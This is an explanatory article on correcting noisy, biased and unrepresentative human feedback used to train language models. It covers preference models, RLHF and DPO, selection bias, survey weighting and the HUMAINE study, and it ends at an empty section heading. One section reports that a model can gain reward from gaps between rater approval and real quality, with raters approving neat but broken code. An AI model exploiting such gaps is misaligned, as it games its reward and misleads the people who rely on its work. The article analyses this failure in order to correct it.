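# Combining noisy human feedback with ground truth when the raters are biased or unrepresentative

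## What is being combined: rater feedback, trusted labels and the errors in each

Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, train and evaluate them partly using human judgement. Most of this judgement is cheap to collect, such as a paid worker picking the better of two answers or a user pressing a thumbs-up button. A much smaller set of labels comes from more trustworthy sources, such as a program that runs the model's code or a doctor who checks its medical advice. The cheap judgements contain errors, and the people who give them rarely represent the people the system serves. Combining noisy feedback with ground truth means using the trusted labels to find and correct errors in the cheap judgements.

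A *rater* is anyone whose judgement a developer uses as feedback, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. A *proxy label* is an easily obtained judgement that stands in for what the developer wants to measure, and a *trusted label* is one the developer treats as ground truth. The *trusted sample* is the set of items with trusted labels. The *target population* is the group of people whose judgement the feedback should represent.

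### Where proxy labels come from

The classic source of rater feedback is the paid pairwise comparison. To train models to summarise Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid freelancers and workers from labelling services to choose the better of two summaries of a post. Their public dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. Vendors now sell comparisons commercially. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a typical contract, in which a vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks, and says a smaller contract costs around $500,000. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

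User votes cost almost nothing, and they come from the people who use the product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on an answer. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. When a user's first-day heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. This correlation may simply reflect that users who liked the product from the start left more hearts.

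AI judges are the newest source of proxy labels. A developer gives a language model a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and asks which answer fits the principle better, or has the model score a single answer against a checklist. Lambert dates reliable AI judging to models of GPT-4's class. He reports that AI-made preference data perform about as well as human data in academic work, but that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. A consistent error in an AI judge will recur in every verdict it gives.

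### From labels to a trained model

From a comparison the developer learns only which answer won. Training needs a number for each answer, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent. A lead of 1 gives answer A a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing.

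The model treats disagreement as random variation around one common score. If 60 percent of raters prefer A to B, A's fitted score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, whether every rater leans slightly towards A or the raters split into two firm camps. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which popularised this approach, added an allowance for raters who make mistakes at a constant rate, however far apart the two scores are. This accounts for carelessness but not for a bias that raters share. If 80 percent of raters prefer a flattering false answer to a dry true one, the false answer's fitted score is higher by ln 4, about 1.39, and more raters of the same kind make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

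A *reward model* extends these scores to answers that nobody has rated. It is a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model by adding an output layer for the score. Training minimises the average of

−log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the answer that the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. The loss is small when the preferred answer has a clearly higher score. Votes on single answers need a different set-up, and Han and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score tracked the change in the live rate of hearts with a correlation of 0.95. This is strong evidence that the classifier predicts hearts, which is a different matter from predicting whether an answer is correct.

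*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the *policy*, the model that writes the answers. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

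where π_ref is the model before this training, KL measures how far the two models' answers have drifted apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those the raters saw. By the raters' own standard the method works well. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers preferred the summaries of a small RLHF model to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) contains a warning that applies to such results: judging a model with the same workforce that trained it is "perilous", since a good score proves a fit to those raters and leaves open whether they capture what matters.

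*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The developer can then fit the policy directly to the pairs by minimising the average of

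−log sigmoid(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

DPO keeps Bradley–Terry's assumption about raters. Its updates also give the most weight to pairs that the current policy ranks opposite to the label, including those where the rater's label is wrong.

### Correct answers and wanted answers

A label can be wrong only relative to a target, and feedback serves two different targets. The first is factual or functional quality, such as whether the code runs, the proof holds or the dosage is right. The trusted label for this is a test result, a checked proof or an expert's audit. In some fields such labels are easy to produce, and Lambert describes a branch of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, that relies on automatic checks of correctness. The second target is what people want, such as the tone of an answer or how it handles a contested moral question.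 No test exists for this, so the trusted label is the considered judgement of a representative sample of the target population.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, makes a related distinction between raters who supply evidence about something and raters who have authority because they represent a population. He shows that the two roles call for different designs. To establish a fact, a developer wants raters who know the subject and may exclude the rest, but learning what a population wants requires a random or representative sample, which excluding less expert people would distort. Agreement between raters is a sign of quality when there is one right answer, but not in a poll, where people may simply have different views.

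Majority voting also has different effects on factual and preference labels. If raters judge a factual question independently and each is right more often than wrong, the majority is right more often than a single rater, and its accuracy rises with the number of raters. But if 60 percent of a population want blunt answers and 40 percent want gentle ones, a majority label discards a real difference in preference. Dropping raters who fail *gold questions*, items whose answer the developer already knows, can likewise improve factual labels but remove a minority view from preference data. The opposite mistake is to make a model reproduce the split in public opinion on a factual question. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the public holds, which a model should be aware of but should not assert in half of its replies.

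Many projects fit neither target exactly. Coyne describes another role for raters, which is to extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to decide. Stiennon and colleagues used raters this way, defining a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments" and training their labelers to match those judgments. In such a project the researcher's label is ground truth by definition, and high agreement with it does not show that the wider public would agree too.

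The word "considered" in the second target matters because people often answer without holding a view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people's answers to the same political question months apart bore little relation to each other. Ghafouri and colleagues then examined two datasets of human ratings of AI outputs. Removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that inconsistency shifts ratings in a particular direction rather than only adding scatter. But random answers on a bounded scale pull an average towards the middle, so scatter alone would produce some shift. Inconsistent annotators may also come disproportionately from certain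 groups, in which case removing them makes the sample more considered but less representative.

The choice of target can reverse the apparent source of error in a single dataset. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 items on which four annotators judged whether one statement follows from another. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the pooled labels and explanations, including their own. Measured against the consensus label, errors varied mostly by item, with a standard deviation of 0.74 between items and 0.30 between annotators on the model's scale. Measured against each annotator's own later judgement, errors varied mostly by annotator, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. Four people are too few to estimate precisely how much annotators differ in general, but the two analyses used the same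 original labels and differed in the standard of correctness.

### Noise, rater bias and selection bias

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and wants to know what share of its answers are correct. It has 10,000 answers labeled only with a user's up or down vote. For another 500 answers, picked at random from the same pool of voted-on answers, it also has an expert's verdict on correctness. The votes are proxy labels, and the 500 verdicts are trusted labels.

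The standard error of a share p, estimated from n independent labels, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 10,000 votes it is at most half a percentage point. For 500 verdicts it can reach 2.2 points. The votes therefore give a precise figure for how often users approve, and the verdicts give a rougher figure for how often the assistant is right. The gap between the observed share of upvotes and the share of correct answers splits exactly into three parts:

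- *noise*: the observed share of upvotes minus the share that would emerge from endless voting under the same conditions;
- *rater bias*: that long-run share minus the share of correct answers among those that attract votes;
- *selection bias*: the share of correct answers among those that attract votes minus the share among all answers.

Collecting more votes reduces the noise but does not change either bias. Quadrupling the number of votes halves the standard error.

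Chew and colleagues illustrate noise with an annotator who, when tired or distracted, marks the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true in one session and false in the next. Such slips go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out as more labels are added. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If the labelers' errors had been independent and their accuracy the same on every item, agreement would have reached 81 percent. Shared errors may explain part of the shortfall, but some items were also harder than others, and the researchers' own labels contained noise.

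Han and colleagues observed a rater bias in which users tend not to react positively when the chatbot refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse. Their classifier learned to penalise valid refusals, and trying to filter out such data helped only marginally. In the company's data, a correct warning that two medicines do not mix could lose votes in the same way, and another 100,000 votes would only reinforce the penalty. The number of different raters matters as well as the number of labels. Chew and colleagues describe an annotator without medical knowledge who twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures. More labels from that person repeat the error, but other annotators may outvote it. Neither more labels nor more raters will remove a *shared bias*, one that most raters have in common, and agreement among the raters does not reveal it.

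Selection bias arises because only some users react, and only to some messages. In Han and colleagues' data, about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages received a heart. The hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them to close a chat on a warm note. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chat models in production, describes a similar pattern with thumbs-up votes. Users voted on the final, concrete answer and not on early clarifying questions, and a reward model trained on these votes came to favour long answers over asking what the user meant. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearted messages in their training data to 10 percent, which gives the classifier more positive examples but adds no information about users who never react.

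The company can detect rater bias by comparing its 500 verdicts with the votes on the same answers. Because all 500 answers had received votes, this comparison cannot reveal selection bias, which can far exceed the noise in large datasets. To cover the assistant's whole output, the company would have to draw the trusted sample from all answers, including those nobody voted on.

Trusted labels also contain errors. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the researchers agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time on one set of summaries, and about 65 percent on the hardest comparisons. After discussion, agreement rose to about 95 percent, either because the researchers may have corrected oversights or because they may have deferred to one another. A single expert's verdict on a hard item is therefore less reliable than the term "ground truth" suggests, and any bias the experts share passes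 into anything corrected with their verdicts.

### Models that know more than their raters

Shared bias becomes harder to avoid as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute describes this problem as "systematic human error" in the research agenda of The Alignment Project, an international fund. The Institute assumes that a model produces text, code or actions whose quality is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it immediately. Human raters state preferences about these outputs, and developers use the preferences to train the model. The Institute also assumes that the model knows more about the task than the raters and any AI assistants helping them. The problem is how to train the model so that its outputs are actually good.

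The agenda's example is a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell, from reading it, whether or how it will run. All of them may approve the same neat but broken program. Because they lack the same knowledge, a hundred judges may do little better than one, and training on their approval rewards neatness. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a reward model learns what humans approve of, and a policy can gain reward from any gap between approval and quality. The paper cites work from 2022 in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

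The agenda proposes studying several remedies, including weighting judgements by the rater's stated confidence, pooling several raters, letting them discuss a case first and giving them more time. These could reduce noise and catch errors that at least one rater can notice. If no rater can see the error, the correction has to come from outside the rating process. For code, that can be as simple as running it. For long research reports or advice whose effects take years to appear, an equivalent check is expensive or slow, and the experts who would supply the trusted labels may have less knowledge than the model.

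## Raters who do not represent the target population, and what weighting can repair

Selection bias can distort feedback even when every rater is knowledgeable and honest. Raters recruited from one country or age group, for example, may want different things from everyone else. Pollsters, who faced this problem long before AI developers did, usually give more weight to responses from the kinds of people the pool has too few of. This corrects only for differences that somebody has recorded.

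### The exact size of the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the error that selection causes. Take a target population of N people, n of whom respond. Let Y be a person's answer, say 1 for preferring response X and 0 for preferring the alternative. Let R be 1 if the person responds and 0 if not. Writing avg for an average over the whole population, the mean answer among respondents is

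avg(RY) / avg(R).

Subtracting the population mean, avg(Y), gives the error:

[avg(RY) − avg(R) · avg(Y)] / avg(R).

The numerator is the covariance of R and Y, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its mean is f = n/N and its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). With σ for the standard deviation of Y, the error becomes

ρ · √(f(1 − f)) · σ / f = ρ · √((N − n)/n) · σ.

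When people who prefer X respond more readily, the correlation ρ is positive and the sample mean is too high. The square root depends on how much of the population is missing. The standard deviation σ is zero when everyone agrees, and then a single respondent gives the right answer. The formula is plain algebra and holds for any sample, random or not, as long as people's recorded answers are true. In a later talk, *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data* (2022), Meng adds the condition that everyone in the sample belongs to the target population.

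In a simple random sample, responding is correlated with the answer only by chance, and ρ² averages 1/(N − 1). This cancels the N inside the square root, which is why a poll of 1,000 people works about as well for a large country as for a small one. Self-selection removes this cancellation. If people's habits fix ρ at some value, the error equals ρ√(N − 1) times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, so it grows relative to the margin of error as the population grows.

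*Effective sample size* puts the damage on a familiar scale. It is the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate as the data at hand. A random sample of size m has an average squared error of about σ²/m, and setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives

m ≈ [n/(N − n)] · (1/ρ²).

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the late polls together held the opinions of up to 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. For ρ he turned to a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, and compared its unweighted figures for confirmed voters with the actual result in each state. The correlation between responding and voting for Donald Trump averaged about −0.005. Since n/(N − n) is 1/99, the effective sample size is

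(1/99) · (1/0.005²) ≈ 404,

or roughly 400. A correlation of that size looks negligible. It arises if 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters respond and 1.05 percent of everyone else. In an evenly split electorate the pooled polls would then put Trump at 47.5 percent. The usual formula for 2.3 million responses gives a margin of error below 0.1 points, whereas a random sample of 400 has a margin of about 5 points.

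The figure of 400 is more useful as an illustration of the formula than as a measurement of the polls, because Meng applied one survey's correlation to a pool of many and left out the weights that pollsters use. His evidence that Trump's supporters were less likely to respond is stronger. If response habits determine ρ, a state's error, measured in standard errors, should grow with the square root of its turnout, giving a slope of 0.5 on logarithmic scales. The fitted slope was 0.44 for Trump's vote, with a standard error of 0.09. For Hillary Clinton's vote it was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.16, which is consistent with no selection.

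The same arithmetic applies when the population is a chatbot's answers instead of people. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers and half of them satisfy the user. Users vote on 1 in 750 of the satisfying answers and 1 in 1,500 of the others. The company collects 10,000 votes, two-thirds of them on satisfying answers, so it overestimates satisfaction by 17 percentage points. The correlation between whether an answer satisfies the user and whether it gets a vote is only about 0.01, yet the 10,000 votes are only as accurate as a random sample of 9 answers.

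More data helps once it covers most of the population. Meng compared records covering 80 percent of a population with a random survey of 1 percent of it that had a 60 percent response rate. The records give the better estimate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. Chatbot feedback covers a far smaller share of its population than those records do. A company also can't calculate ρ from its votes alone, because they come only from people who responded (R = 1). Meng could calculate it only because the election produced an official result.

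### Big surveys with a known answer

Vaccination records provided a similar check on a larger scale. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of US adults who had received a first dose against COVID-19. A survey that Facebook ran with Carnegie Mellon University collected about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000 per wave, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos about 1,000. By mid-May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, the Household Pulse by 14, and the Axios–Ipsos poll by 4.2. For estimating uptake in April, a week of Facebook responses was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

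The same result appears elsewhere, although small surveys are not always accurate either. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that in India, about 25,000 weekly responses to the international version of the Facebook survey were only as accurate as a random sample of 2 people, and a much smaller designed survey was only as accurate as a random sample of 9. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 German surveys and found that 29 missed the official vaccination rate by more than their margins of error. The median error was 9.8 percentage points.

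Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They pointed out that Meng's formula measures only the error in population averages, while their survey was meant to detect local outbreaks and trends. A bias that is the same everywhere cancels out of a comparison. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the Facebook survey did in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Bradley and colleagues agree that the state rankings improved by May. They also found that the bias grew month by month, so the survey overstated both the vaccination rate and how fast it was rising.

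This dispute matters for AI because developers often care more about which of two models is better than about the exact share of satisfied users. Comparing both models on votes from the same biased pool can give the right winner if the bias affects both equally, but it gives the wrong one if the voters particularly like one model's style.

Comparisons over time require rater bias to stay constant, and there is evidence that it does not. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes for "both are bad" still rose by 1.71 points a month from May 2023 to August 2024, among both returning voters and newcomers. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked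 a winner showed no trend. A company tracking approval of an unchanged product would therefore have seen a decline caused by its raters, but side-by-side comparisons of two models would have been largely unaffected. Chen and colleagues were able to remove most of the drift by measuring it on other unchanged models in the same month, which cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points.

### Poststratification

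When a developer needs an estimate for the target population, the simplest repair is *poststratification*. The developer sorts the votes into groups after collecting them, estimates the preference within each group, and averages those estimates, weighting each by the group's share of the target population instead of its share of the rater pool.

Suppose 1,000 raters compare response X with an alternative. Of these raters, 80 percent belong to group A, perhaps people under 40, and 20 percent belong to group B, but the two groups are equally large in the target population.

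| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the target population | 50% | 50% |
| Members who prefer X | 70% | 40% |
| Weight of each vote | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 |

X's raw share is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 percent, and its poststratified share is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 percent. Multiplying every vote by the weight in the table gives the same result. In the Bradley–Terry model, X's lead over the alternative shrinks from ln(0.64/0.36), about 0.58, to ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.20. If only 25 percent of group B had preferred X, weighting would have lowered X's share from 61 percent to 47.5 percent and changed the winner.

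Weighting has a price in noise, since half of the result now rests on 200 people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the size of an equally weighted sample with about the same noise:

n / (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here the mean weight is 1 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 1.5² = 0.5625, so the 1,000 votes count as 1,000/1.5625 = 640. The standard error rises from 1.5 points to about 2. That is a good bargain for removing an error of 9 points. With only 20 votes, the added noise would use up almost the whole gain.

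Kish's effective sample size measures only the extra noise from unequal weights, so it is accurate only if the weights have removed the bias. Meng's also includes any bias that remains after weighting. A week of the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of more than 160,000 by Kish's formula but below 10 by Meng's.

Poststratification removes the bias completely if, within each group, people who vote have the same preferences on average as people who do not. It therefore helps to define the groups by traits that affect both who votes and what they prefer. Weighting on a trait that affects only who votes adds noise without reducing the bias.

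### Small groups and partial pooling

A developer who weights votes by several traits at once soon has too few votes for each combination of traits. Three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations make 36 combinations. Adding gender and four levels of education makes 288, so 1,000 votes would average about 3.5 per combination, and many combinations would have none.

*Multilevel regression with poststratification* replaces each combination's own average with an estimate from a statistical model. The model starts from an overall preference and adds an adjustment for each trait, such as being over 55 or being a Democrat. It learns from the data how much groups tend to differ, and it pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group with m votes is

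overall mean + [m/(m + k)] · (group mean − overall mean),

where k is the variance among people within a group divided by the variance between groups. Suppose 60 percent of all voters prefer X and groups typically differ from the average by 10 points. The variance within groups is then about 0.24 and the variance between them is 0.01, so k is 24. If a group has 4 voters who all chose X, the estimate for it is 66 percent. A group with 400 voters, 70 percent of whom chose X, gets 69 percent. The last step is ordinary poststratification: the developer averages the estimates for all the combinations according to their shares of the target population.

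The method can even produce an estimate for a combination of traits that no voter has, by adding up the adjustments for each trait. That estimate is only as good as the assumption that these adjustments simply add up. When a small group holds unusual views, partial pooling makes it look more like the majority than it is, and only more votes from that group will correct this.

### HUMAINE: AI ratings with population weights

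Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, applied this approach to 28 AI models in a project called HUMAINE. They work for Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, and used its platform to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. So that no group would be too small to analyse, they set up 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons in each. Participants chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two anonymous models at once, and judged the models on five questions, including which one was better overall.

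The statistical model extends Bradley–Terry to allow for ties and group differences. Each AI model i has a general skill θ_i and an adjustment u_i for every age, ethnic and political group. For a given rater, the advantage of model i over model j is

η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (1/√3) · (U_i − U_j),

where U_i adds up model i's adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances of a win for i, a tie and a win for j are in the proportion e^η : ν : e^(−η), with ν fitted to the frequency of ties. Partial pooling keeps the adjustments small unless the votes support them. To get a population figure, Petrova and colleagues averaged the adjustments for each trait using census shares and added the result to the general skill.

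This is a simplified form of multilevel regression with poststratification. It needs only the share of each age, ethnic and political group, not the number of people with each combination of traits, but it cannot represent a preference specific to one combination, such as young Republicans. The political shares are also less reliable than the others. Petrova and colleagues describe their weights as census data, but Bradley and colleagues note that US census agencies may not ask about political preference and that no undisputed benchmark for it exists.

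Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. Raters' preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one, so a pool of mostly young raters would have ranked it too high.

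Ranks exaggerate such differences somewhat, because many of the lower-placed models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in score moves a model several places. Comparing age with the other two traits is more informative, since noise of a similar size affects all three. HUMAINE also had relatively few preferences to weight on some questions. On trust, ethics and safety, 65 percent of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10 percent on the overall winner.

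The population weights correct only for age, ethnicity and politics, and Petrova and colleagues leave gender, education and socioeconomic status for future work. All the participants had also signed up for paid online studies, and a 60-year-old who does that may be more comfortable with chatbots than other people that age. HUMAINE's raters are far better documented than those on an anonymous website, but its results describe the general public only if such differences do not affect the ratings.

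### Importance weights for many traits

Another way to handle many traits is to give each rater a weight directly. The *importance weight* for a rater with traits x is

w(x) = (frequency of x in the target population) / (frequency of x in the pool).

In the example with groups A and B, this gives 0.625 and 2.5, as before. With dozens of traits, a developer cannot count the frequencies but can estimate their ratio by training a classifier to distinguish the raters from a reference sample of the target population. If both samples are the same size and the classifier gives a rater a probability q of belonging to the reference sample, the rater's weight is q/(1 − q). A rater with q = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with q = 0.2 gets 0.25. The usual version in survey research weights each respondent by the inverse of their estimated chance of responding.

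Weighting can let a few people dominate the result. If someone's chance of responding to a survey is estimated at 0.1 percent, their answer gets a weight of 1,000. If the true chance was 0.2 percent, that weight is twice what it should be. Developers can cap the largest weights, which steadies the result but lets some of the bias back in. Meng doubts that any such technique can bring ρ, the correlation between responding and the answer, down to the level of a random sample in a large population. A smaller reduction still helps, because effective sample size scales with 1/ρ², and reducing ρ by a fifth raises the effective sample size by more than half.

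The noise from weighting also compounds with each trait corrected. Suppose the pool is split 80 to 20 on several unrelated traits, while the target population is split evenly on each. Correcting one trait reduces 1,000 votes to an effective sample size of 640, correcting three reduces it to 262, and correcting five reduces it to 107. A developer therefore has to choose the traits that matter most for the preference in question or recruit a better-balanced pool, as HUMAINE did.

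To train a model on the weighted feedback, the developer multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by its rater's weight. The developer can also weight responses instead of raters, which corrects a different imbalance.

### Who votes on public sites and who clicks

All of these methods require information about the raters, which is missing for much AI feedback. For example, the vote log that Chatbot Arena released in August 2024 holds about 1.8 million comparisons. It records the prompt's language, the conversation's length and whether it involved code or mathematics. It identifies voters only by a scrambled code based on their network address and, according to Chen and colleagues, does not include their age, education or nationality. An analyst could therefore weight the votes by language or topic but not by any trait of the voter.

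The limited evidence suggests that voters are unusual. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a comparison site that the French government runs for French speakers. Participation is voluntary and leans towards people already interested in AI or digital tools, partly because the organisers promoted the site through schools and institutions. Visitors may also come to test the models, using shorter and simpler prompts than they would for a real task. The prompts may therefore be unrepresentative as well as the people, and reweighting the people does not correct this.

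Frequent voters can also have a large influence. *3D Arena* (2025) reports on a site for comparing AI-generated 3D models, where 8,096 people had cast 123,243 votes. About 300 people, or 3.7 percent of voters, cast more than 50 votes each and together supplied at least 12 percent of the total. Weighting each person equally would reduce their share of the influence to 3.7 percent. The paper nevertheless describes participation as broad, because 61.6 percent of voters cast ten votes or fewer.

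Even fewer people use feedback buttons. Han and colleagues' figure of one heart per thousand messages is typical. *UXBench* (2026) found 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant. In the same sessions, users repeated a request 10,337 times, which may be a sign of dissatisfaction that almost never led to a click. Professional users click a little more. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that 0.6 percent of turns in a coding assistant received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

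A company usually knows more about its users than a public website does, including their country, subscription and history of use. It can use this information to weight the clicks so that occasional users are not underrepresented. Whether this weighting is enough depends on why people click.

### Errors that weighting leaves in place

Weighting cannot help a group that is absent from the pool. If nobody from group B had voted in the earlier example, calculating B's weight would require dividing by zero. The developer would know that 70 percent of group A prefers X but nothing about the other half of the target population, so the true share preferring X could lie anywhere between 35 and 85 percent. A multilevel model would fill the gap with a guess based on other groups. Chatbot feedback omits people who tried the product and gave up on it, whose opinions might be the most useful. The Axios–Ipsos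 poll recruited people by post and gave tablets to those without internet access. Those without access numbered only 21 in one wave, but leaving them out moved the vaccination estimate half a point further from the truth.

Unrecorded traits cause a similar failure. The Facebook survey weighted its responses by age, gender and other traits, but not by education. Even after weighting, the share of people without a college degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine, was nearly 20 points lower in the sample than in the population. The Household Pulse weighted by both education and race, yet its estimate of vaccination was still more than ten points too high in late May, so those two traits were not the whole explanation. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political affiliation and living in a rural area, which neither survey weighted for, also played a part.

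Bradley and colleagues also tested how much of the difference between the surveys' errors came from the choice of weights. They took one wave of the Axios–Ipsos poll and reweighted it using only age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did. The poll's overestimate grew by one point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. Most of the difference therefore came from how the surveys found their respondents.

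A further problem arises when people's opinions affect whether they vote. In the two-group example, 70 percent of A and 40 percent of B prefer X. Suppose that in both groups, people who prefer X are twice as likely to vote. Then 82 percent of the voters from group A will prefer X, because 2 × 70 / (2 × 70 + 30) is about 0.82, and so will 57 percent of those from group B. If 80 percent of the votes still come from group A, the raw figure is 77 percent. Poststratification gives 70 percent, but the true figure is 55, so correcting the mix of groups still leaves an error of 15 points. Finer groups would not help as long as people who prefer X are twice as likely to vote within each of them.

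By Meng's formula, the error of a poststratified figure is the sum, over all groups, of the group's share in the target population times its own ρ · √((N − n)/n) · σ. Weighting corrects the shares but leaves the correlations within groups. If these have opposite signs, the groups' errors partly cancel. Weighting sometimes makes a figure worse. If the mix of groups pushed the raw figure up and the voting habits within groups pushed it down, correcting only the mix can leave a larger error.

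In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated user feedback on a language model, making the chance of a click depend on the topic and on how satisfied the user was. They then tried to recover average satisfaction from the clicks. The plain average of the clicks was off by 25 to 43 points. A statistical model given good information in advance about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click came within 4 to 13 points. Versions without that information missed by 22 to 33 points, hardly better than the plain average. It was impossible to tell from the clicks alone whether users were satisfied or merely more inclined to click when satisfied.

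A company can get the missing information by asking a random sample of users, including those who never click, for their opinion and persuading most of them to reply. Knowing the groups still helps, because their sizes can guide how many users to ask in each.

### Choosing the target population

Weighting adjusts the feedback to match a target population, which somebody has to choose. In the running example, 64 percent prefer X in the current pool, which is 80 percent group A. If both groups count equally, 55 percent prefer it. In a wider public that is 90 percent group B, the figure falls to 43 percent and X loses. Each figure is correct for its own population, and choosing which population should count is a value judgement about whose preferences a system ought to follow, which more data cannot settle.

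A company may naturally choose its current users as the target population, since they use the product, pay for it and live with its faults. But current users are partly a result of earlier design choices. Petrova and colleagues warn that models tuned to a narrow, technically skilled group may keep excluding everyone else, because people put off by the product never enter the data that could improve it. The company also has to decide whether to weight each person or each message equally. Weighting messages equally suits a company that wants most conversations to go well, but it gives the heaviest users the most influence.

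The adult population of a country is a more democratic target, and census figures make it practical. It suits a system that a government offers to everyone, or one so widespread that it affects public life. But it gives people who will never use the system as much say over its tone and habits as people who use it daily. It also gives small minorities little weight, even on the questions that concern them most, such as how a chatbot should talk about a disability. Giving each group equal weight regardless of its size protects minorities better, but it counts some individuals many times more than others.

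Hardly anyone has tried to represent the world's population, because of the cost, although in principle it seems the obvious target for a model with users in most countries. Petrova and colleagues kept to the United States and Britain because of their budget and because they needed census data for the weights. Such practical limits can decide whose preferences count without anyone having argued for that choice. Some people who do not use a model also have a claim to be represented, such as patients whose doctors consult it or applicants whose letters it screens. They do not appear in feedback logs, and there is usually no census table for them.

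The definition of the target population needs a date as well as a place, because voters in Chen and colleagues' study judged the same models more harshly in 2024 than in 2023. A developer who is unsure which population to target can calculate the result for several. If X wins in all of them, the choice of target does not affect the decision. If the winner changes, as it does here, the developer has to decide whose preference should prevail and explain why.

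## Estimating how reliable each rater is

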